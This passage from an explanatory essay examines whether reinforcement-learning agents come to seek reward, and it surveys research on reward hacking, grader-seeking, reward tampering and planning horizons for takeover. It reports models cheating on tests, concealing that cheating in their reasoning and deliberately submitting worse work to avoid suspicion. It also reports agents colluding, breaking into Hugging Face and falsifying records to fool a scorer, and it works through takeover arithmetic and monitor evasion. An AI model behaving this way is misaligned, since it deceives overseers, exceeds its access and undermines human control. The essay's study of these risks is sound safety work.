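Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, replied to a version of this worry from the computer engineer Wei Dai. Dai imagined an agent that sees its reward as an input, becomes curious about the number, and asks itself whether to try to increase it. He thought training would push the agent towards yes even if it first answered no, because yes would bring more reward. Pope answered that the algorithm only adjusts for things the agent has actually tried. If the agent leaves out the bad news on one in every thousand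 bad evenings, it needs about 20,000 evenings on average before training can reward the omission once. That would take decades in a town but little time in a large training run, and a system that has read about flattery may try leaving out bad news much sooner.

Another commenter asked what would happen if part of the network already weighed actions by their predicted score, even faintly. The update would strengthen that part whenever it favored the rewarded action. Turner doubted that the part would exist at the start, and he expected that simpler habits would leave little for further updates to strengthen. In the bus example, once habit alone makes revising the timetable 99% likely, a score of 0.8 moves the parameter by only 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, compared with 0.4 at the beginning. But on the evenings with bad news, the agent habitually writes the lower-scoring report, so if it happens to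 omit the news, the adjustment is nearly the full 0.9. Habits therefore limit how much the agent learns to care about scores, but mainly where the score and the task agree.

Turner also answers that the agent might avoid such experiments. Daniel Filan wrote this out as a story, which Turner approved. In it, training first makes the agent honest. The agent then realizes that it would be rewarded for tricking people and that this would change it, so it never comes close to trying. Filan doubted the story, because a complicated environment also rewards the habit of trying new things in case they turn out well.

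Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might learn, took a middle position. Reward and task completion go together in the early examples an agent sees, so he thought it hard to predict whether the agent would come to want one, the other, or both. He would have weakened Turner's claim to say that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

### Cohen's replies

On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen questioned whether a system could earn far more reward than any person could without trying to. He allows exceptions, such as a chess program that earns reward at a superhuman rate just by trying to win. Turner would say that this program wants to win at chess, and Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning. Cohen thinks these are two descriptions of the same program. He prefers his own because it makes clear that the program needs an enormous inductive bias towards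 one explanation of where its reward comes from, so people can ask whether a given system has that bias.

The two descriptions are equivalent only if the program is certain that reward comes from winning. Suppose a fault gives it a reward of 1 after a lost game. A program that believed reward comes from winning, but wasn't certain, would now have evidence against that belief. A program that wanted to win would have no such belief to correct, and could treat the 1 as a scoring error. The same holds for the agent in the town, and I think this is where the two sides disagree. Cohen's agent relies on reward to learn what its goal is, while Turner's agent already has a goal and treats reward as one more event in the world.

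Cohen's run of unfamiliar games is his best reason to expect agents of his kind, because a player there has to treat the score as evidence about its goal. He adds that the word "reward" isn't essential. A network that learned to watch the number at the bottom of a Super Mario screen, and took that number to be the whole point, would have a reason to interfere with what it saw of the number. This is persuasive about agents that must find out their goals from a score. A system that can read instructions has another source, and it can take on a new task without ever seeing a score. (Cohen would reply that instructions also arrive through a physical channel.)

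On evolution, Cohen answers that people do fairly well at passing on their genes, and that they don't do better because evolution is a slow and rather dumb optimizer that is still adapting us. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them, since it selects only on lives people have actually lived. A training program with a learned model of the world could simulate sperm banks and improve its policy before any existed. Cohen expects future algorithms to be much faster than evolution at discarding policies that miss out on reward.

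If he is right, simulation would also weaken Pope's reply to Dai, because an agent could try tampering in its model of the world and learn from the imagined reward without touching the real reward channel. But this forecast is about algorithms that train on imagined experience, and it doesn't show that the simpler methods in Turner's essay produce reward optimizers.

The other analogy is with a single human life. Brains seem to learn from reward, yet most people don't organize their lives around getting as much dopamine as possible. Cohen answered in 2022 that people are not pure reinforcement learners. Teenagers feel attracted to others before any sexual experience could have rewarded them for it, so their genes must supply some goals directly. He suspected that other instincts block shortcuts to reward, which would explain why people find it gross and pointless to chew food and spit it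 out. He accused his opponents of assuming that the brain starts out random and learns only from reward. A commenter replied that he had misread their theory, in which the brain also learns to predict its own inputs and genes fix the reward circuits.

Christiano also thought that human brains do too much besides reward learning to be strong evidence for Turner's view. Nor does the human evidence clearly support Turner. In a footnote, he guesses that most people, offered either pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without the pizza, would take the pleasure unless they needed the calories. This doesn't refute him outright, because he doesn't think pleasure and reward are the same thing in the brain. And if instincts keep people from chasing reward, it matters whether an AI has anything similar. A language model begins reinforcement learning with habits from a vast amount of human writing,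 and Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not yet analyzed what difference this makes.

### Whether the reason for seeking reward matters

A commenter on Cohen's essay described a monk who works out that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but declines them because they would change what he wants. The monk is consistent with Assumption 1, since his hypotheses about reward are as good as anyone's, but he doesn't pursue the reward he has correctly predicted. The commenter also pointed out that someone may chase a high score in a video game because they are competitive or like games, without caring about reward in itself.

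Cohen replied that if an agent is trying to maximize its reward, we can work out what follows without knowing why. Cohen's example was that if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, we could predict that he would be caught and jailed without knowing why he wanted to get in.

This is right for as long as the agent keeps trying, but its reason for trying affects when it would stop. A man who wants to enter the White House to deliver a letter may turn back if a guard at the gate takes the letter. Suppose the agent in the town pursues high scores because they have always gone with well-run buses. Once it overwrites the memory cell, the score no longer reflects how well the buses run, and the agent has lost its reason to care about the score. The 2022 argument requires an agent that still cares about reward when the number no longer goes with the things it used to accompany. A player in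 an unfamiliar game might well care about reward in this way, because it has nothing else to go on, but the monk does not.

An agent with goals other than reward might still seize the button. Pope remarked that the robot would probably want control of it to make sure that "its values aren't updated in a way it wouldn't endorse," which he classed as seeking power, not reward. In the town, an agent that cares about buses would have a reason to take the keyboard away from the woman if it learned that the council planned to retrain it to cut routes, even though it doesn't care what number she types. People would lose control in this case too. But this agent only has to stop others from changing it, so it wouldn't necessarily keep adding defenses the way an agent guarding a perfect score might.

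*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) contains a more formal argument of this kind. It considers every goal consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assumes that the agent has learned one of them. It then proves that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown if given the choice in a new situation. For example, suppose the agent can shut down or continue to any of nine other outcomes, and its training has no bearing on any of the ten. If its goal ranks them at random, shutdown has only a one in ten chance of ranking first. Real goals are not drawn at random, and training that rewarded agents for accepting shutdown would rule out many of the worrying ones. The proof also assumes that the agent has learned a single goal, when it might have only a collection of habits. If the proof's assumptions hold, though, being right about reward would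 not be enough for Turner to show that trained agents are safe.

### What Turner changed his mind about

As developers reported more models that "reward hack," people began to ask Turner whether he had been wrong. He answered in a later essay that they were confusing two behaviors. His claim was about systems that seek the reward signal for its own sake, but nearly all of what developers have observed is specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. He warns that even a model that writes about getting higher reward might be using loose language for doing well, copying how AIs talk in its training text, or treating reward as a means to something else. Only a model that values reward in itself would count against him, and he says nobody knows how to tell these cases apart reliably.

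He did withdraw his 2022 argument that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it took hold early in reinforcement learning, before the system had learned what reward was. That may be true of children and of robots trained from scratch, but a language model has already learned the concept when reinforcement learning starts. This is one reason he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely. Another is that he thinks developers could easily cause it on purpose, perhaps just by telling a model to prioritize reward.

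He still holds that reward is not an agent's goal by definition and that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals. He also still expects that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimize the reward signal, and he cites an Anthropic experiment in which tampering was very rare. Of these claims, the expectation is the one that evidence could overturn, and he has made two predictions based on it.

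The first is that nobody will credibly publish a case of a trained system that meets all of these conditions:

- Offered a clear choice, it takes a higher reward signal without the task over the task without a higher signal, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks.
- It came to behave this way through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so.
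- It tries to influence the signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

The second prediction is that even if such a system appears, nobody will show that reinforcement learning alone produced it. Researchers could refute this by getting the same result from a model that had never read about AI, by reliably removing the stereotype of the badly behaved AI from a model and finding that the behavior remains, or by credibly ruling out the stereotype as the cause.

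Turner's predictions are much easier to check than anything in the 2022 argument, but confirming them would not show that a system is safe. A system that tampered with its reward one time in ten would be consistent with them, and the town would still not want it running the reservoir. A clean record would also be weaker evidence of safety as systems improved, because an agent that people can still retrain has a reason to behave well whatever its aims.

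### Which motives training favors

More recent work compares reward-seeking with other motives that would do equally well in training. *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), by Alex Mallen of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes three broad groups. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something close to it in the chain of causes that leads from a model's behavior to developers keeping and using the model. Schemers do well in training only because this helps them gain influence for some later purpose. Kludges have a mix of narrower motives that together produce the same behavior. All three earn about the same reward, so reward alone can't determine which one emerges.

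Mallen argues that training could produce reward-seeking because it is a single goal that applies to every task. Training strengthens a habit of checking timetables only on evenings that involve timetables, but it could strengthen an interest in the score every evening. Reward-seeking also needs less reasoning than scheming. A schemer has to keep in mind that it is behaving well only to serve a distant aim, and that thought may fade if training never uses it. One reader objected that "do well on the evaluation" is a tiny part of what a system has to know. If learning to run buses is just as hard for a reward-seeker as for a system with a patchwork of narrower motives, wanting reward makes learning almost no easier, and there is little reason to expect it.

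Mallen's own reasoning also supports the idea that training could produce motives close to reward-seeking. A system might care only about the return on its present action, Gₜ in the formula above. If the sole reward comes at the end of an episode, each action normally has the same return, so this system behaves like one that wants reward for the episode. But it would find a takeover harder, because a takeover takes many actions and the system would choose each one only for that action's return. Another system might want to be the model that developers deploy, and would give up reward to achieve that.

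Mallen proposes "honest tests" to find reward-seekers. Developers would truthfully offer a system full control over its own training, inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that cares only about present reward should accept if it believes the offer. One that wants to be deployed should refuse, because developers may not release a model that accepts. Training systems until they pass would be a mistake, because it could replace a visible reward-seeker with something harder to spot. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen calls the analysis speculation and says much of it might turn out to be wrong.

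A LessWrong post written mainly by Anders asks whether such systems would care about reward beyond the current episode. He thinks systems that care only about the current episode are most likely, because reinforcement learning favors them, particularly when several agents train together or training continues during use. But he thinks it is "not obvious" what developers will get. A system might bring longer-term goals from its earlier training and behave well so that those goals aren't trained away. This matters for the 2022 argument, which concerns agents that plan far ahead. Even so, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks a system interested only in the current episode would plausibly try to seize the reward process if that would raise its reward before the episode ended. In *Scheming AIs*, he still ranks schemers as the most frightening group.

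### Which agents each argument covers

Byrnes was reluctant to generalize about reinforcement learning agents. He agreed with the view that reinforcement learning is a kind of problem and not a method for solving it, so the systems called by that name can have little in common. In one design he considered, a model of the world learns by predicting what comes next, while other parts learn from reward which situations and actions to favor. Such an agent could plan years ahead with an excellent model of the town, but it would choose among its plans by learned ratings. In a situation it had never met, such as an overwritten memory cell, those ratings would depend on whatever had been associated with reward. The 2022 argument therefore requires an agent that plans with a world-model and also compares its plans by the reward they will bring.

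| Kind of agent | Where reward enters | Which argument covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Searches possible futures for the most reward, as AIXI does | In choosing every action | Cohen's, and Turner agrees |
| Network trained from nothing on a fixed task by policy gradients | Only in the updates | Turner's |
| Has to learn each new goal from rewards it sees as it works | In the evidence it uses to choose | Cohen's best case among trained agents |
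| Plans with a world-model but rates outcomes by learned values | In the updates to the ratings | Neither settles it; the ratings could favor the task, the number or both |
| Language model trained on text and then on reward | In updates to a system that already has the concept | Disputed; Turner is less confident than he was |

Today's chatbots mostly belong in the last row, and most of them don't receive a reward signal while they are in use, so they can't run Cohen's test then. Mallen points out that a reward-seeker may still act as though it will be scored, because it can't be sure that a given conversation isn't part of its training.

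## What experiments and incidents show about trained models

Researchers have plenty of evidence that trained language models game their tasks. They have much less evidence of tampering, and in the cases they have seen, the models tampered in order to pass a test.

### Gaming the task

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text-based games that gave them opportunities to cheat. Most of the models cheated more as the games got harder. Instructions to obey the rules reduced the cheating but did not end it, and adding stress to the prompt made little difference. Models that could remember earlier games tended to cheat again once they had started. They may have learned that cheating works, without any change to their parameters, or they may just have copied their own earlier behavior.

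Reinforcement learning can also produce cheating that developers have explicitly forbidden. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four open-weight models were trained on coding tasks after being given a description of three ways to cheat. The accompanying instructions ranged from asking the models to cheat to forbidding it. All four learned to cheat, and forbidding it only delayed and reduced the cheating. In its reasoning, one model identified the methods as reward hacks but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

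In a further experiment from the same study, the instructions did not mention cheating, and the models got the information earlier, from made-up documents about the test system. All four cheated again. The two Qwen models concealed the cheating in their written reasoning about 30% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B nearly always did, mostly by leaving it out. So a model can cheat in its code while its reasoning looks innocent, even when nobody has trained it to conceal anything.

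The clearest case in a commercial model is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the summer of 2026. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gave it software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.

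Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made METR's measurement of its time horizon almost useless. METR normally counts a run that breaks the rules as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR trusts its test (eWeek, 2026, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*). OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, but OpenAI did not hide the problem, and its own documentation for the model acknowledges instances of cheating (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

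Gaming may also spread to other behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that training a model on overt reward hacking made it behave worse on prompts unlike its training prompts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe this result as models coming to treat approval from the grader (the automated process that scores a model's output) as a target separate from the task. They add that the damage shrinks, but does not disappear, if the training instructions bring the intended behavior closer to what the grader rewards.

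### Acting for the grader

A model that cheats might have learned a few tricks, or it might have learned to find out what the grader rewards and do that. These are hard to tell apart for the same reason that the box and the camera are. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to do what the developers want will act the same as one that tries to get a high grade.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research (an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI) and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. Neither set of documents described how AI models behave, so the models had no example to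 imitate. For any behavior f, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, leadership doesn't) − R(leadership wants f, grader doesn't)

where R is how often the model does f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The original model already favored the grader, and the training may not have been strong enough to overcome this.

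The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a stretch of reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. On coding style, averaged over 14 tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the opposing party was the users, the leadership or an invented European law. When neither party was the grader, their preference between the two changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the others.

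Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
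| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint is more honest than the earlier one when it believes the grader rewards honesty, so a developer who tested it only under that condition would be pleased with it. A similar pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

The beliefs in these experiments were implanted, and the models did not always recall them. The late checkpoint is not the model that OpenAI released. A reader of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* noticed that the released o3 scored lower on that post's test than two of its training checkpoints, and tentatively suggested that safety training explained the difference. But reward hacking seems to strengthen the tendency to side with the grader in other models too. After gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat in training, its average gap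 in favor of the grader on one coding habit rose from 33 to 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 to 15.

The models' reasoning provides similar evidence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. According to their post on OpenAI's alignment site, metagaming increased during this kind of training in o3 and newer models, in alignment tests, ability tests and games. However, a comment under *Metagaming matters* on LessWrong mentions an environment with about 100 variants in which only one, a request for a realistic phishing email, drew extensive reasoning about grading. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post critical of the research, quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya's statement that successful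 reward hacking stayed very low over the same period of training.

Højmark and colleagues report similar evidence from inside Anthropic's models. A monitor reading the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its reward fell. This is good evidence that attention to the grader was increasing the model's reward, as Christiano and Finnveden had predicted in their replies to Turner.

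In the town example, a model like this would write its reports to get a high score from the woman, without caring much whether the town was in good order. That is enough for it to mislead her about the reservoir. But this behavior falls short of the proximal model, because her judgment still determines the score and the agent leaves the keyboard and the memory cell alone.

### Changing the score itself

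Direct evidence about reward tampering is older and more limited. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, the 2024 experiment that Turner cites, Anthropic started by training Claude on milder forms of gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and gradually nudged it towards rewriting its own reward function, the code that computes its score. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was plainly broken.

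The rate of tampering is low, but it is less reassuring because Claude occasionally tampered after learning to game other tasks. The experiment is also weak evidence about newer models, which have had much more reinforcement learning. Even a low rate can matter if a model makes enough attempts. At one in 4,000, a system with 100 opportunities a day would be expected to tamper about once every 40 days.

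Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints searched for or read grading scripts in up to a third of samples on some tests. Reading a script doesn't change the score, but an agent that wanted to tamper with the script would first have to find it.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos describes a model that also tried to protect a score it got by cheating. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." Like the agent that overwrites the memory cell and keeps the buses running, it gave up something now to make discovery less likely. But it stood to lose only the result of one task, and it did nothing to stop anyone from checking.

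### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known case of AI agents trying to tamper with their own scoring happened in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of agents at once. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some found a way to communicate, and hundreds went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

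OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were operating under reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

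The trouble began with unsolvable tasks in ExploitGym, where an estimated 30 to 40% of targets cannot be broken into in the way the task requires. The test's developers had not intended this. An agent stuck on one of these tasks could expect a score near zero from honest work, so by the comparison between r and q, even a small chance of cheating successfully was worth taking.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of the tasks. They did not submit these answers directly, because they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the answers would have passed. The agents spent days trying to fool the scorer by replacing their targets with easier ones, falsifying their own records and interfering with the grading process.

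At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain an action whose recorded result an agent had faked, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial. Faking the records was an attempt at reward tampering as well as gaming, because the agents thought the records were part of the channel that would deliver their score. The agents never found a general way past the scorer during the period the investigators studied.

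The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents were looking for data there from other runs of the test that might show how the scorer worked. The investigators had AI assistants classify the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and an agent could have several.

| Motive that appeared in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
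| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the assistants picked one main motive for each agent, about 60% were after the scorer and about 30% were after solutions or records. This changes the picture OpenAI first gave. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and quoted OpenAI's description of them as acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem." The article also suggested that the models may not have known they were doing anything wrong, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognized that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway. One wrote, "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

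These findings have limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail, and they could not rule out that the model misled them. Their investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* says OpenAI traced the behavior to more than two months before the break-in and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

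### Reward, task or test

An agent that wanted to do the hacking task well would have had little reason to continue after concluding that the task was impossible. These agents kept going, so they seem to have wanted a passing mark. But the mark came from an evaluation, which developers normally use to measure a model, not to train it. If that was the case here, the agents had no reward signal to secure. They may have pursued a pass anyway out of habit from training, because they believed training was still going on, or because they were trying to do what the instructions appeared to ask for.

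The incident also doesn't show whether the agents would prefer reward to the task, because the task was impossible and they didn't have that choice. Turner's prediction about reward optimizers therefore doesn't apply to the incident, or to the o3 experiment, where the model broke a promise but didn't try to alter the reward signal.

Some agents gave up their chance of passing to help others, which is hard to explain as a pursuit of reward. They ran experiments on the scorer that could ruin their own results. The findings would reach the message board only after their runs had ended. Many believed the scorer would reject them anyway, or had little time left, so the sacrifice was small. One agent with plenty of time left agreed to run such an experiment after others pressed it, reasoning that its prospects might already be close to zero.

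The agent that first proposed these experiments considered a riskier one near the end of its own run. It put the chance that the experiment would help below 5% and the risk of spoiling its result at perhaps more than 20%, and decided not to run it. Here a trained model weighed the costs and benefits of an experiment on its own scoring, as Assumption 2 describes. Its question was much narrower than the one in the 2022 argument, since it already knew that it wanted a pass and was only trying to find out how passes were awarded.

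Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle what the model's goal is, either, for the reasons Turner gave. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) makes the reading more precise by having a second model examine the reasoning of an assistant whose user claims to be one of its graders. The second model records separately whether the reasoning mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer, and whether it expresses suspicion of a test.

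A model's suspicion that it is being tested can reverse what a result means. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model decides to side with users because it thinks graders will reward that, so it looks loyal to users while acting for the grader. They implanted beliefs through training documents partly to avoid this problem, since a preference stated in the prompt looks like a test. Forkast reported that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment evaluation in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower rate does not necessarily mean that Sol was less aware, because a model can act on a belief that it never writes down.

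Højmark and colleagues' method also can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer in Mallen's sense, because both change their behavior when their beliefs about the grader change. Schoen and Nitishinskaya likewise say that metagaming may be hard to classify definitively as either.

### Whether any system has defended its reward against people

In these experiments and incidents, models cheated on tests, and sometimes they hid the cheating or tried to alter how a scorer would see it. Each was trying to influence the result of its current task or of other agents' tasks. None of the cases shows a model taking control from people to stop them from changing its reward later.

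The Hugging Face agents had more opportunity than any other known system, and they mostly used it against automated systems. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about falsifying their records were always trying to deceive the automated scorer. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but rarely about hiding from people. The clearest examples of hiding were misleading labels on malicious files sent to Hugging Face.

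One agent came somewhat closer to guarding its access. It considered keeping a method from the other agents until it had read the data it wanted, in case heavy use led someone to fix the weakness. Even this plan concerned only the next few hours. When Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, one that was still running noted that its access had expired and that it would wait. Another told the message board that its stolen credentials no longer worked.

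The agents' behavior did support one of Cohen's expectations, that AI watchers would not protect people from other AIs. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none that did. Some thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. However, nobody had asked them to keep watch or offered them reward for it, so the town's idea of rewarding agents for reporting one another was not tested here.

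The behavior fits less well with Cohen's view that moderately capable agents would do better by behaving well, since good behavior earns almost no reward for an agent with an impossible task and a few days to run. The agents also had no obvious reason to care what happened after their runs ended. A system that expected to earn reward for years would have more to lose from being caught, but also more to gain from making sure nobody could interfere.

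The independent account covers only part of what happened. OpenAI told the investigators that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and that the break-in to its own systems continued after the review period ended on July 13. By that date, the agents had also gained administrator control of a software system that OpenAI's agents shared. The investigators do not know what, if anything, the agents used that control for.

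## Planning horizon and short-sighted agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a few days to run and were trying to pass a test. The 2022 argument requires an agent that looks much further ahead, because seizing a reward channel takes time and usually sacrifices some reward, and the agent can recover that loss only through later rewards. Cohen said on the podcast Hear This Idea that he finds it hard to imagine an agent attempting a takeover if it cares only about the next hour, but that the idea of lengthening that horizon makes him nervous.

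If developers could keep an agent's planning horizon short, they would weaken both its motive to take control and Assumption 4 without solving the puzzle of the box and the camera.

### Horizon, experience and episode

A short-sighted agent can still know a great deal. Suppose the agent in the town works in shifts of one evening, and each night its developers add the shift to its training data. After ten years it has learned from about 3,650 evenings and may understand the council better than the woman does, yet it can still choose tonight's actions only for tonight's score. Cohen says on the podcast that an agent can use its whole history to predict what its actions will do without caring about the reward in the next episode.

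Episode length is separate from how much an agent discounts future reward. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about its immediate reward, not the rest of its episode, and an episode can be longer than developers think. Mallen, in Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. If an AI writes a report and then earns a separate reward for checking it, those are two episodes, even within one conversation. If developers give a single score to a month of work by many copies, the whole month is one episode.

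Mallen argues that the risk of a takeover depends on how long an episode a reward-seeking system believes it is in when it has the power to do damage. A system that expects its reward after one small piece of work is unlikely to have time for a takeover, but one that regards its entire working life as a single episode might.

### How far ahead the agent must look

A takeover yields more expected reward than compliance when its chance of success, q, exceeds the average reward for compliance, r, but that comparison left out the time preparation takes and the reward the agent loses during it. In an invented example, compliance yields a reward of r = 0.8 per step. Preparing a takeover takes k = 1,000 steps and reduces the agent's reward by c = 0.1 at each step. The takeover then succeeds with probability q = 0.95. The agent receives 1 per step if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

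If the agent has a firm cut-off, it counts the next H rewards equally and ignores the rest. Compliance is then worth 0.8 × H, and a takeover is worth

0.7 × 1,000 + 0.95 × (H − 1,000) = 0.95 × H − 250

So the takeover increases the agent's total reward only if H is more than 250 / 0.15, or about 1,667 steps. In general, the condition is H > k(q − r + c) / (q − r), provided that q > r.

If the agent discounts instead, it never stops counting. The first 1,000 steps carry a share 1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰ of the total weight and all the later ones carry γ¹⁰⁰⁰, so the takeover pays if

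0.7 × (1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰) + 0.95 × γ¹⁰⁰⁰ > 0.8

This requires γ¹⁰⁰⁰ to be above 0.4, and therefore γ to be above about 0.9991. The table shows what happens when preparation costs less.

| Reward lost at each step of preparation | With a firm cut-off, takeover pays beyond | With discounting, takeover pays if γ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,667 steps | 0.9991 |
| 0.01 | 1,067 steps | 0.9972 |
| 0.001 | 1,007 steps | 0.9950 |
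| 0 | 1,000 steps | 0 |

With a firm cut-off, the threshold horizon never falls below the 1,000 steps that preparation takes, because the agent gives no weight to reward after the cut-off. Discounting sets no such minimum. At γ = 0.995, a steady reward adds up to only 200 steps' worth, yet 1,000 steps of preparation would still be barely worthwhile for an agent that loses 0.001 of reward per step while preparing. If the agent loses no reward by preparing, preparation is worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.

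Preparing for a takeover could easily require little sacrifice of reward, since much of the preparation may overlap with honest work. The agent in the town has to learn how the council's computers work to repair them, and it would need the same knowledge to seize them. Heavy discounting still helps in practice. At γ = 0.9, the gain from a takeover 1,000 steps away that requires no sacrifice of reward is less than 10⁻⁴⁵ units, which no real agent could estimate. But this protection comes from the agent's imprecision, whereas a firm cut-off in its planning horizon would stop even a perfect planner.

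A firm cut-off is therefore the more reliable limit, if developers know where to put it. In the example, the threshold is five thirds of the preparation time, so an agent that could prepare in 300 steps would reach it by looking only 500 steps ahead. Nobody knows how quickly a system more capable than people could prepare. The length of a step also matters, because 1,667 steps take more than four and a half years at one per evening but only 28 minutes at one per second.

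The cut-off also rules out good projects. Suppose the council wants a tram line. The roadworks would lower the woman's score from 0.8 to 0.7 for 1,000 evenings, and then the trams would raise it to 0.95 permanently. The takeover would have the same effect on the score, so an agent that looks 1,500 evenings ahead would attempt neither.

### Approval in place of foresight

A method from Google DeepMind aims to get the tram line without the takeover. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to care only about its next reward, but add to that reward an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval." In place of the discounted total Gₜ, training favors the action a in situation s that has the highest value of

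rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval. In the town, the woman might add 0.15 to the evening's score when the agent takes a sensible step towards the tram line, which more than makes up for the 0.1 lost to roadworks. She doesn't need to recognize a step towards a takeover as dangerous. If she merely fails to see the point of it, she adds nothing, and training gives the agent no reason to repeat it.

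MONA addresses what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two actions to get an undeserved reward. They prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control its present situation and reward, including the approval, but not any later situation or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control its present and later situations and rewards up to the end of the episode.

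They tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings and gave both methods the same feedback.

In the first setting, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass its own tests. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward rose while its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model got a lower measured reward and wrote better code.

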